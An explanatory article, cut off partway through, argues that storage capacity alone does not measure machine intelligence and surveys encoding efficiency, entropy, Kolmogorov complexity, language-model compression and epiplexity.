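# Why raw storage capacity overstates a computer's intelligence: bits stored versus bits usefully encoded

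## The argument from storage capacity to human-level AI

People have long gauged how close computers are to human-level thinking by comparing a machine's storage capacity, the amount of data it can hold, with an estimate of the brain's. One example is *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when AI might match human abilities. The group estimated that a human brain holds 10 to 100 terabytes, based on counting synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Disk space cost about $30 per terabyte at the time, so storing the contents of one brain would have cost $300 to $3,000. Spread over five years of round-the-clock use (43,800 hours), that is $0.007 to $0.07 an hour. The group last revised the estimate in September 2017.

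Matching the brain's computation looked far more expensive. AI Impacts estimated that hardware and electricity would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, based on traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer moves data around a large network. On those figures, storage costs between a seventy-thousandth and a twenty-millionth as much as computation. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives a much wider range, from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour, when computation is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), which counts steps of arithmetic. Seven cents of storage is little even compared with the $2 estimate.

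The claim is only that in 2015 a person could buy enough disk space to store what a brain contains, if the estimate of those contents was right. A careless reader concludes that computers have caught up with the brain on memory, so a human-level mind should now cost about as much as a laptop.

AI Impacts did not draw that conclusion. It listed storage as one partial cost among several and warned that it might have left out substantial hardware costs. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, written for the same group, Grace (2015) described two extremes. At one extreme, the brain relies on easy ideas, and human-level AI arrives almost as soon as someone can afford the hardware. At the other, the brain depends on algorithms nobody has found, and having the hardware is "basically irrelevant". She thought most possibilities lay in between. She added that history can test the first extreme,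 because if the world passes the point of human-level hardware and nothing happens, hardware cannot have been overwhelmingly important. She was writing about computing power, but the test is even easier to apply to storage. Any laboratory could afford a few thousand dollars' worth of disks in 2015, and buying them did not produce human-level AI.

The comparison remains popular. Gizmodo compared an estimate of 1 terabyte for the brain with a 2-terabyte external drive on sale for under $100. The Russian newspaper article *Ученые наконец подсчитали, сколько информации способен хранить человеческий мозг* (Российская газета, 2026) put the brain's capacity at 2.5 million gigabytes, as much as 20,000 smartphones of 128 gigabytes each. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2,500, so whether a single consumer drive appears to outdo a person depends on which one is used.

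### Bits, disks and parameters

A bit is a choice between two values, usually written 0 and 1. Eight bits make a byte, which has 2⁸ = 256 possible values, so one byte can represent any one of 256 letters, digits or signs. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes, so the AI Impacts range is 80 trillion to 800 trillion bits.

*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) distinguishes two meanings of the word "bit". The first is a place in the hardware that can hold a 0 or a 1. A 500 GB disk has four trillion such places, whether it is empty or full. The second, from information theory, is the amount of information that halves a receiver's uncertainty. Disk makers count places, and the total is the device's raw capacity, regardless of what the places contain.

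Computers store data mainly on disk and in working memory (RAM). Disk is large, cheap and slow, while RAM is smaller and faster, and the processor uses it constantly while a program runs. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) priced disks, taking its figure of $30 per terabyte from the lowest entry in a public list of drive prices. Disk prices later fell and then climbed back. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, checked his own receipts and found that a 20 TB drive he had bought for $12.50 per terabyte in November 2024 cost $27.50 per terabyte two years later. At that price, enough disk to match the brain's estimated capacity costs $275 to $2,750, close to the 2015 estimate.

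The kind of store matters more than the year. According to Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, a 2 TB solid-state drive, which is much faster than a spinning disk, can now cost $400 or more. That is about $200 per terabyte, or $2,000 to $20,000 for the brain. Nor is speed a side issue. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card a reading rate of about a trillion bytes per second. At that rate, one pass through 100 TB would take 100 seconds, and an ordinary disk is far slower. A machine that had to search everything it knew before each reply would make poor company. (People evidently do not search everything either, which is why they need reminding.)

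A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. What a model has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers set during training, each of which usually takes 4 to 32 bits. A model with 100 billion parameters fills 50 GB at 4 bits each and 400 GB at 32 bits each. Storing the same parameters at 32 bits instead of 4 takes eight times the space, but nobody would expect it to make the model eight times as intelligent.

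### Three premises and two conclusions

Written out, the argument from storage goes like this:

1. Human-level cognition needs some number of stored bits, B.
2. The machine can hold at least B bits.
3. A bit in the machine does the work of a bit in the brain.

Some people conclude from this that the machine has enough memory for human-level cognition, while others draw the stronger conclusion that it is as intelligent as a human.

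The modest conclusion follows from the three premises, but the strong one does not, even if they are all true. A condition is necessary for a result when the result cannot happen without it, and sufficient when it guarantees the result. Under Premise 1, B bits are necessary, but they may not be sufficient. Lungs, for example, are necessary for singing opera, but most people with lungs cannot sing it.

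A stack of blank disks can satisfy all three premises while doing nothing. Suppose the stack holds 100 TB, B is no more than that, and each bit on the disks could hold whatever a bit in the brain holds. Premise 3 could be read more strictly, as requiring the machine's bits to already do the work of the brain's bits. But even if an engineer copied the entire contents of a brain onto the disks, the stack would still need a program that can use those contents and a processor fast enough to run it. If premise 3 also includes the program and the processor, the conclusion follows, but only because the premise already contains it, and the number of bits no longer contributes to the argument.

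Arguments from computing power have the same gap. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough to do what the brain does. Each time, he added the condition that the computer has the right software, "which may be very hard to create". It would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it. Training a system can take far more computation than running it, so a computer that can easily run a finished system may be far too small to train one. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

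Few people defend the strong conclusion without qualification. Carlsmith notes that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made the best-known forecasts of this type, both recognized that hardware alone would not be enough and offered further arguments about software. The strong conclusion is mostly something readers infer from a comparison with a cheap drive.

A necessary condition can rule things out. Byrnes uses it this way against a claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes replies that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, however clever the programmer. He suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to recompute whatever it cannot store.

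Even this use needs care, because B almost always comes from an estimate of what the brain holds. Such an estimate is evidence that B bits are enough, but not that fewer would fail. Carlsmith notes that for computing power, too, it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is strictly required. A program can also recompute data instead of storing it. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every connection strength, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

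### Encoding efficiency

The argument depends most on premise 3, which gets the least scrutiny. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* explains the objection well. Any sector of a hard drive can hold any data, so its bits are interchangeable. But a synapse might have 256 possible states that serve only to keep its own response in balance, and it couldn't then be used to remember another digit of pi. In that case, it would be a mistake to count the synapse as a byte of memory, even if the number of states is accurate.

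The remedy is to ask what share of the bits does the job in question. Encoding efficiency is the number of useful bits divided by the number of raw bits that hold them:

encoding efficiency = useful bits ÷ raw bits

Which bits count as useful depends on the task, so anyone who quotes an efficiency has to say which task they mean. A fair comparison between a machine and a brain then multiplies each one's raw bits by its efficiency. Comparing raw bits alone gives the right ratio only if the two efficiencies are equal. It overstates the machine's relative capacity if the machine uses its bits less efficiently than the brain does, and understates it if the brain is less efficient. The definition alone does not determine which is the case.

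Byrnes added an extreme example in 2024, after deciding that he had blurred the distinction in his original essay. The example is a language model with 100 billion parameters, all set at random and then trained on a single token (a word or a piece of one). At 16 bits per parameter, the model has a raw capacity of 1.6 trillion bits. If it chooses among 100,000 possible tokens, it can learn at most about 17 bits from one token. If everything it has learned from text counts as useful, its encoding efficiency is about one part in a hundred billion.

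Byrnes suggests that the rest is still useful during learning, because a learner needs spare room to keep track of a great many unlikely guesses in case evidence builds up for one of them. He thinks this explains why practitioners often get better results from training a large model and then shrinking it than from training a small one. On this view, the spare bits stop being useful once learning ends, so the efficiency depends on whether it is measured during or after learning.

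A computer can store more bits than it usefully encodes for several reasons. Some of its storage may be unused, as on a new disk. Some bits may be redundant because they repeat what other bits already determine. If two frames of a film are identical, the second adds nothing. Hilbert and López estimate that a megabyte of uncompressed video from 1986 holds only as much information as a sixtieth of a megabyte in a good 2007 format. Random data, such as a record of a trillion coin tosses, has no repetition to remove, but it also has no pattern that would help with anything else.

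A system can also fail to retrieve information it has stored when a task calls for it. Byrnes imagines a man who looks at a painting and is reminded of nothing until a friend mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade. He had the memory all along but didn't recall it without the cue.

Irrelevance is the easiest problem to overlook, because irrelevant bits can be accurate, well organised and expensive. Business Today's *How 1.4 Petabytes of data from a brain speck can ‘mass humble’* describes how researchers at Harvard and Google imaged one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The images took up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 TB), 14 times the upper AI Impacts figure for everything an entire brain stores. The images record the shape of the tissue in very fine detail, whereas the AI Impacts figure concerns what the brain remembers, so using the size of the images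 to estimate the brain's memory would produce an enormous error.

Such losses add up quickly. In an invented example, a law firm has a 1,000 GB disk and a program that answers questions about the firm's contracts. Only contract text that the program can find counts as useful, and each text counts once.

| What comes off | GB removed | GB left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 1,000 |
| Empty space | 400 | 600 |
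| Repeated copies | 300 | 300 |
| Random test data that someone forgot to delete | 100 | 200 |
| Files missing from the program's index | 50 | 150 |
| Photographs and other files unrelated to contracts | 120 | 30 |

The encoding efficiency is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. Ten such disks have a raw capacity of 10 TB, the lower AI Impacts figure for a brain. The firm would need 334 disks to hold 10 TB of useful material at the same efficiency.

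Multiplying the shares that survive each step, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.75 × 0.2, also gives 3%. This works only because each share is a fraction of what the previous step left. Published figures rarely fit together this way. Suppose two auditors survey the occupied 600 GB separately. One reports that half of it consists of repeated copies, and the other that 80% has nothing to do with contracts. Multiplying 600 GB by 0.5 and by 0.2 gives 60 GB of useful text. But if all the repeats are photographs, the 120 GB of contracts contains no repeats, and the true figure is 120 GB. If the contracts are a single gigabyte saved 120 times, the true figure is 1 GB. Both auditors' percentages are correct in each case, so the percentages alone are not enough to calculate the amount of useful text.

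Losses can also offset one another. A second copy of a contract is redundant while the first is readable, but if the first becomes unreadable, the program can answer the question only by using the second.

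## Stored data and the information it contains

The information content of stored data is the fewest bits to which the data can be reduced without losing anything, given a stated decoder. The decoder is whatever turns the short version back into the original. If a law firm stores two copies of a contract, for example, a program could replace the second with the short instruction "print that again". Subtler kinds of repetition can be shortened in the same way.

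There are two standard ways to measure how much information stored data contains. Claude Shannon's, from 1948, is based on probabilities. The other, from the 1960s and named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is based on computer programs.

### Entropy

Shannon's measure, entropy, describes a source of data, such as a coin that someone keeps tossing. If the source produces outcome i with probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is

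H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here −log₂ pᵢ is the number of bits that an ideal code uses for outcome i, and the sum averages this number over all outcomes. An outcome with probability 1/1,024 takes ten bits. Heads and tails on a fair coin each have probability 1/2 and take one bit, so the entropy is 1 bit per toss, and no code can record the tosses in fewer bits on average.

If a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads gives 0.152 bits of information and tails gives 3.322, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per toss. A record of 1,000 tosses at one bit each takes up 1,000 bits but contains about 469 bits of information.

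Nobody can write down 0.152 of a binary digit, so the saving has to come from coding several tosses together. This code handles them in pairs:

| Two tosses | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.81 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 0.09 | 10 |
| Tails, heads | 0.09 | 110 |
| Tails, tails | 0.01 | 111 |

The average is 1.29 bits per pair, or 0.645 per toss. Coding longer groups brings the average closer to the entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, and Shannon proved that no lossless code can average less than that.

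The formula requires probabilities, which are easy to state for a coin toss but not for the data on a hard drive. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that the true distribution is often unknown and may not exist. For example, it is unclear what the probability of *Hamlet* was before Shakespeare wrote it.

### The shortest program

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of data as the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then stops. This definition doesn't use probabilities. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random, because a short program can calculate them.

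A file's complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it. A program in one language can run in another with a translator, so switching languages changes the complexity by at most the translator's length. That length is negligible for a large file, but for a single paragraph the translator can be longer than the rest of the program.

Most strings have no short program because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Compression is useful only because the files people keep are among the rare strings that can be shortened substantially.

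No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Suppose a 100,000-bit program could. A programmer could add a loop that goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and prints the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. The loop is short, and writing the number "one million" takes about 20 bits, so the whole program is far shorter than a million bits. But it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist.

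Trying every program in order of length doesn't help either. Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance.

A compressor can still give an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that prints the data. A compressed file and its decompression program together form one such program, so the shortest cannot be longer than the two combined. This limit may be far too high. For example, the common compressor gzip searches for repetition only within the last 32 kilobytes, so if a disk holds two copies of a film, gzip will not detect that the second repeats the first.

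A file that shrinks when compressed had redundant bits, but one that doesn't may still contain a pattern the compressor missed. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that gzip reduced the parameters of a small language model to only 92% of their original size, and LZMA2, a stronger compressor, reduced them to 89%. The remaining 89% is not necessarily knowledge. Byrnes's model with random parameters would probably compress no better, even if a programmer had filled it using a standard random-number routine. In that case, a few lines of code and the routine's starting number would reproduce all 100 billion parameters.

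### One biography, counted in full

Nobody knows the true information content of real files, but it can be calculated exactly for data generated by a known random process. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with biographies of invented people to measure how much a network can memorise.

A sample biography describes Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996. She grew up in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and works for Meta in Menlo Park. The text has six sentences and 333 characters, including spaces and punctuation. At 8 bits per character, it takes 2,664 bits to store.

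Each fact is a random choice from a list of equally likely values, so it carries log₂ of the number of values:

| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Working city | Follows from the employer | 0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

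Every month in this world has 28 days, so birthdays fall only on days 1 to 28. The working city is always the location of the employer's headquarters, so the sentence about Menlo Park takes up 280 bits of text without adding any information to the sentence about Meta.

The ratio is 2,664 ÷ 47.6, or about 56 to 1. If only these facts count as useful, the encoding efficiency of the text is 1.8%.

That total leaves out the name, which is one of 160 million possibilities and adds 27.3 bits. Including it lowers the ratio to about 36 to 1. Each fact can also appear in any of 50 sentence templates, and the six sentences can come in any of 720 orders. If all of these are equally likely, these choices add 43.4 bits. Reproducing the text letter for letter therefore takes about 118 bits, which lowers the ratio to 23 to 1.

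These figures all assume that the decoder already has the lists. To turn "employer number 117" back into a company name, it needs the names of all 263 employers. The four lists of cities, universities, majors and employers, plus a headquarters for each employer, come to 1,126 entries. If the entries average 20 characters, they take up about 180,000 bits, 68 times as much as the biography. Sending the lists would be wasteful for one biography, but spread over a million biographies they add less than a fifth of a bit each.

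In real biographies, a person's birth city gives some information about their university, because people often study near where they grew up. The two together therefore carry fewer bits than they do when drawn independently.

### Where redundancy comes from and what it is good for

Some redundancy comes from file formats. The year 1996 takes 32 bits when stored as four characters, but identifying one of 200 possible years takes only 7.6 bits. Many formats also label every value, so a file of a million birthdays may contain the word "birthday" a million times.

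Raw video takes up far more storage than its information requires, because much of each frame usually resembles the one before. A high-definition frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, which at 24 bits each makes about 50 million bits. At 25 frames a second, a two-hour film takes up 1.1 TB. This exceeds Gizmodo's figure of 1 TB for an entire human brain, but few people would say that the film contains more knowledge than a person has.

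Photographs and sound recordings also take up more storage than their information requires, though to a lesser degree. Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of raw greyscale image data to 58.5% of its original size with PNG, a lossless image format, and a gigabyte of recorded speech to 30.9% with FLAC, a lossless audio format.

Engineers also add redundancy on purpose. The simplest error-correcting code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote when reading it back. If each stored bit has an independent 1% chance of flipping, the vote is wrong only about once in 3,400 reads. Better codes need less extra storage. The Hamming code, for example, stores four bits of data in seven and can correct any single error among the seven.

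Redundancy can also save time. If every record in a file has the same length, a program can jump straight to the thousandth, whereas in a compressed file it may first have to decompress the 999 before it. Strong compression can be extremely slow. *Llamazip* (2025), which describes a compressor based on a language model, used only ten samples of 100,000 tokens from a standard gigabyte of Wikipedia, because compressing all 288 million tokens would have taken too long.

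### How much information English text contains

Most simple English text files use 8 bits per character. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would need only 4.7 bits. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) shows that this number falls as the calculation accounts for more of the regularities in English. Using letter frequencies lowers it to 4.14 bits, pairs of letters to 3.56, and groups of three to about 3.3. Using word frequencies gives 2.62 bits per letter.

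Claude Shannon had no frequency tables for longer groups of letters, so he had people predict the text instead. The subject guessed a passage one character at a time and was told the right answer after each mistake. In one passage of 129 characters, including spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

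In a second version, the subject kept guessing until the character was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Given the preceding 100 characters, the subject guessed right on the first try 80 times out of 100. Shannon calculated from the distribution of guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. A text file that stores each character in 8 bits is thus about 6 to 13 times as large as its information content.

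Shannon's subjects worked without capitals or punctuation, and the hundred samples came from a single book about Thomas Jefferson. He acknowledged considerable sampling error, but his estimate has held up well. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) gave the guessing task to a language model, using 925 stories from Reddit. They measured about 3.7 bits per token (2.56 in the paper's natural-logarithm units). At three to four characters per token, that is roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

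The number might fall further with more context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, also found values within Shannon's range when the models had 100 characters of context. On ordinary web text, the values were still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poetry needed more bits, and its values did seem to level off, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to the poems or to the models' training data. All these measurements are upper limits, since a better predictor might need fewer bits.

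### Language models as compressors

Shannon noticed that his guessing game could compress text. The guesser replaces each correctly guessed letter with a dash and keeps only the letters they missed. An identical twin who always makes the same guesses could then recover the original text.

Two copies of the same language model can serve as the twins. A method called arithmetic coding uses their predictions to turn a text into a short file. It starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a share equal to its predicted probability. It then divides the actual letter's share among the possible second letters, and so on until the text ends. Any number in the final share identifies the whole text, so the compressor stores one with few binary digits. In an example by Delétang and colleagues, the letter A gets the numbers from 0 to 0.45, and AI gets those from 0.09 to 0.36.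 The whole string AIXI takes seven bits, compared with 32 as ordinary text.

If a language model assigns probability P to a text, the text can be encoded with that model in about −log₂ P bits. Training the model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

Delétang and colleagues tested this on a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Their largest model was Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters. The results below give the compressed size as a share of the original, first without and then with the compressor's own size:

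| Compressor | Data only | Data plus compressor |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Small model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla compressed the gigabyte to 83 megabytes, but the model itself takes up 140 gigabytes, so storing both would take about 140 times as much space as storing the original.

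Storing the model takes more space than it saves on one gigabyte of text, but the model only has to be stored once. If the compression rates stayed the same, Chinchilla would start to save more space than LZMA2 at about 950 GB of text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) uses this argument to leave the model's size out of its calculations, which is reasonable only if there is enough text to compress.

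The small model in the table did better than LZMA2 even with its own size included, but it had the advantage of being trained on the first tenth of the same gigabyte. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) provides a fairer test because it used data that differed from the training data. Models with a few million parameters still beat gzip and LZMA2 with the models' own size included. On audio, the best one reached 49%, compared with 54% for FLAC. These small models generally did poorly on types of data they hadn't been trained on, whereas Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, had compressed images and speech better than PNG and FLAC, not counting its own size.

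### What the decoder already has

The two columns for Chinchilla differ in whether they count the size of the model. Someone archiving a gigabyte of text on an empty disk has to count it, but someone sending the text to a computer that already has Chinchilla can leave it out. Grünwald and Vitányi call the quantity without the model conditional complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the data when given some other data as input.

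Shared knowledge can reduce the number of bits needed to send a text by an arbitrarily large factor. If sender and receiver both own the same two novels and nothing else, one bit is enough to "send" either novel, because it only has to select one that the receiver already has.

A less extreme case comes from Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. They used a language model with 7 billion parameters to compress conversations between people and chatbots, and the result was 18% of the uncompressed size. They then gave both sides an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on conversations about the same topic. With it, the figure fell to 9%. An adapter for the wrong topic still brought it down to 13% on average, since conversations on different topics have a lot of language in common. (They measured the uncompressed size in tokens, so these percentages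 aren't directly comparable with those for Wikipedia.)

Figures for language-model compressors vary widely. *Llamazip* reports an average of 2.07 bits per character, while an earlier system, LLMZip, used only 0.84 on a document that was probably not in its model's training data. This matters because a model that has already memorised part of a document can compress it very well, but the missing bits are then stored in the model's parameters.

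A one-megabyte novel might contain only about 125 kilobytes of information for a decoder that already stores English grammar, common phrases and some knowledge of how people behave. These also take up space, but the size of the compressed novel doesn't include it, which complicates any comparison of storage.

### Recordings and gists

Everything so far has been lossless: the decoder gets back every bit. Lossy encoding saves more space by giving up some of the original.

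A one-hour talk recorded at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample takes up about 920 million bits. If the speaker says 9,000 words, a transcript has roughly 54,000 characters. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, it contains about 54,000 bits of information, or about 1/17,000 of the bits in the recording. The transcript preserves the speaker's words but leaves out information about her voice, such as whether she sounded like she had a cold.

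A listener who remembers only the main argument keeps even fewer bits, because the gist can be used to answer fewer questions. For example, someone who remembers only Anya's major and employer has kept 14.7 of the 47.6 bits in her biography and can't give her birth date. If 30 of the 263 possible employers are technology companies, remembering only that she works for one of them takes about 3.1 bits, instead of the 8 needed to identify Meta.

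Rinberg and colleagues measured how much space could be saved by shortening written solutions to 90 competition mathematics problems. They asked a model to rewrite each solution as briefly as it could while keeping enough to infer the right answer. After compression, the original solutions took up 7.3% of their uncompressed size, and the rewrites took up 3.9% of that same original size. The rewrites were about four times shorter before compression but only about half the size after it, because much of the removed text was predictable filler such as "Therefore", which compresses well anyway. The researchers checked the answers but not the clarity of the explanations, so a student might still prefer the long version.

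The most extreme method sends ten bits. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The receiving computer can run its own copy of Haiku to regenerate the questions, so it needs only the ten answers. By comparison, a full solution from Opus to a school-level word problem averages about 3,200 bits.

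On 110 problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not, ten yes-or-no answers from Opus enabled Haiku to solve 23%. Haiku solved 19% when it answered its own questions and received nothing from Opus, so the ten bits added about four percentage points. On algebra problems, Haiku did slightly better alone, at 28.6% compared with 27.5%. The clearest gain came on programming tasks when Opus also wrote the questions, which raised the share solved from 38% to 52%. But the receiver could not then regenerate the questions from Haiku alone, so the message would have to include them and would be much longer than ten bits.

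## Information and the structure a limited reader can learn from it

Suppose someone fills a one-terabyte disk with the results of 8 trillion fair coin tosses. The record's information content is almost certainly about as high as a disk of that size allows, but a reader can learn nothing useful from it. Someone who studied the first half for years would still guess only about half of the remaining tosses correctly. A disk of zeros has almost no information content, and a reader has nothing more to learn after the first glance. A disk of English text has roughly one bit of information for every eight stored, and it is the only one of the three that a reader could keep learning from.

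A law firm encrypts a disk of contracts with a 256-bit key, and a burglar steals the disk. The firm's lawyers can read every contract, but to the burglar the disk looks like random bits. But its Kolmogorov complexity is far below its size, because a program containing the compressed contracts, the key and the encryption routine could print the whole disk. The burglar has no practical way to find that program, since there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys.

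The disk has no learnable structure for the burglar. Learnable structure is the part of the information content in which a reader with limited computing power can find and reuse patterns. The reader can be a person or a program, and the same disk can hold a lot of structure for one reader and none for another.

### Sophistication, depth and usable information

*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) traces one approach for separating structure from noise to a talk that Kolmogorov gave in Tallinn in 1974. The approach splits the description of a string into a structural part and a random part. Grünwald and Vitányi call the size of the structural part the "meaningful" information.

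Sophistication measures that structural part. It is the length of the shortest program that describes a set of strings in which the given string is typical. A string is typical of a set if, given the set, it has no description shorter than its position in a list of the members.

For example, a record of 1,000 tosses of a bent coin contains 900 heads and 100 tails in no particular order. A suitable set is all records of 1,000 tosses with 900 heads, which a program can specify with only a few dozen bits beyond a fixed routine. Picking out the actual record from that set takes another 464 bits, which count as random. For a fair coin, the set is simply all records of 1,000 tosses, so a highly random string also has low sophistication.

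Sophistication has two serious drawbacks as a measure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand. The definition also gives the reader unlimited time, so it ignores the limits on what a real reader can work out. Adding a time limit in the obvious way makes the measure useless, because a small interpreter with a timer can then serve as the structural part of every string, and everything else counts as random.

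The physicist Charles Bennett instead measured a string's logical depth, which is roughly how long a computer needs to produce the string from a nearly shortest description. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) gives two examples. A long string of 1s is shallow, because a short program prints it at once. The digits of π are deeper, because their short program must do a lot of arithmetic. A sequence of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program does little more than copy it out.

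According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), Bennett first considered defining depth as the running time of the shortest program, but a program only a few bits longer might be enormously faster. He therefore allowed programs slightly longer than the shortest. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) proves that depth can depend drastically on how much extra length is allowed. For some sequences of strings, changing the allowance by one bit determines whether depth grows faster than any computable function. Because depth is a running time, dividing it by the number of stored bits does not give an encoding efficiency.

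Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader's limits into the definition. They ask how much the data X helps a reader predict something else, Y, when the reader can use only predictors from a permitted family V:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the average number of bits needed to encode Y with the best permitted predictor that doesn't see X. The second is the average number needed with the best permitted predictor that sees X.

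Suppose half of a company's letters are complaints. Without reading a letter, a program needs 1 bit to record whether the letter is a complaint. If the letter is encrypted and no permitted program can decrypt it, the program still needs 1 bit after reading it, so the usable information is zero. If the program reads the decrypted letter and always gives the right answer a probability of 90%, it needs only 0.15 bits, so the usable information is 0.85 bits.

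Decryption increased the usable information, although in Shannon's theory processing X can't increase the information it carries about Y. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can "create" usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects to that description, arguing that processing only makes existing information easier to use and so doesn't violate Shannon's rule. Both accounts give 0.85 bits for the letter. They disagree about whether to say that the encrypted letter already contained those bits, which makes little practical difference to a burglar.

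To measure usable information, someone must choose the target Y in advance, which poorly suits a system that will face questions nobody has thought of yet. The measure also captures only how well a reader predicts Y, not how much the reader had to learn to predict it.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of what the reader has to learn. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It starts from a message in two parts: a program P that assigns a probability to every possible version of the data, and the data X itself, encoded using those probabilities. The program must be able to calculate a probability, or generate a sample, within a time limit T. The best program makes the two parts together as short as possible:

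P* = the permitted P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is an average over the data that the source might produce. The two lengths then receive separate names:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the number of bits in the best model of the data that a reader with limited compute can run, and time-bounded entropy is the information that remains unpredictable even with that model.

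In Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, for example, each person's working city follows from their employer. A program can store a list of the 263 employers and their cities, or it can encode the city separately in every biography. Each entry in the list takes about as many bits as it saves in one biography, so storing the whole list shortens the total message only when there are more than about 263 biographies. The list counts towards epiplexity only in collections larger than that, which is one reason epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data.

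The best program for a disk of coin tosses treats every string as equally likely. That program is tiny, so the epiplexity is close to zero, and the time-bounded entropy is about 8 trillion bits. Both are close to zero for a disk of zeros.

Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity differ most clearly from the older measures when the disk is filled by a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking string. With a 256-bit seed, the Shannon entropy of the output is only 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for a reader who doesn't know the seed and has a realistic amount of time, a secure generator's output has time-bounded entropy close to its full length and epiplexity close to a small constant. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

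The burglar's disk shows a weakness in the formal definition, which limits the time needed to run a program but not the time needed to find it. The theorem averages over seeds that the reader doesn't know, but the stolen disk has one particular key, and a program with that key built in is both short and fast. The definition would select that program, although no burglar could find it. The practical estimates largely avoid this problem because they count the computation spent on training.

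Finzi and colleagues proved, again under a cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This guarantees very little structure, because at that minimum rate, doubling the data would add only a fixed number of bits. The evidence that real data contains far more structure comes from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

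Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each one has absorbed. Counting the bits in a network's parameters would greatly overestimate that amount, especially for a large network trained on little data.

The simpler of the two methods, prequential coding, uses the network's loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the next token with the network's predictions. The loss falls as the network learns. For each training token, the method subtracts the final loss from the loss at that point in training. The estimate is the sum of these differences. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

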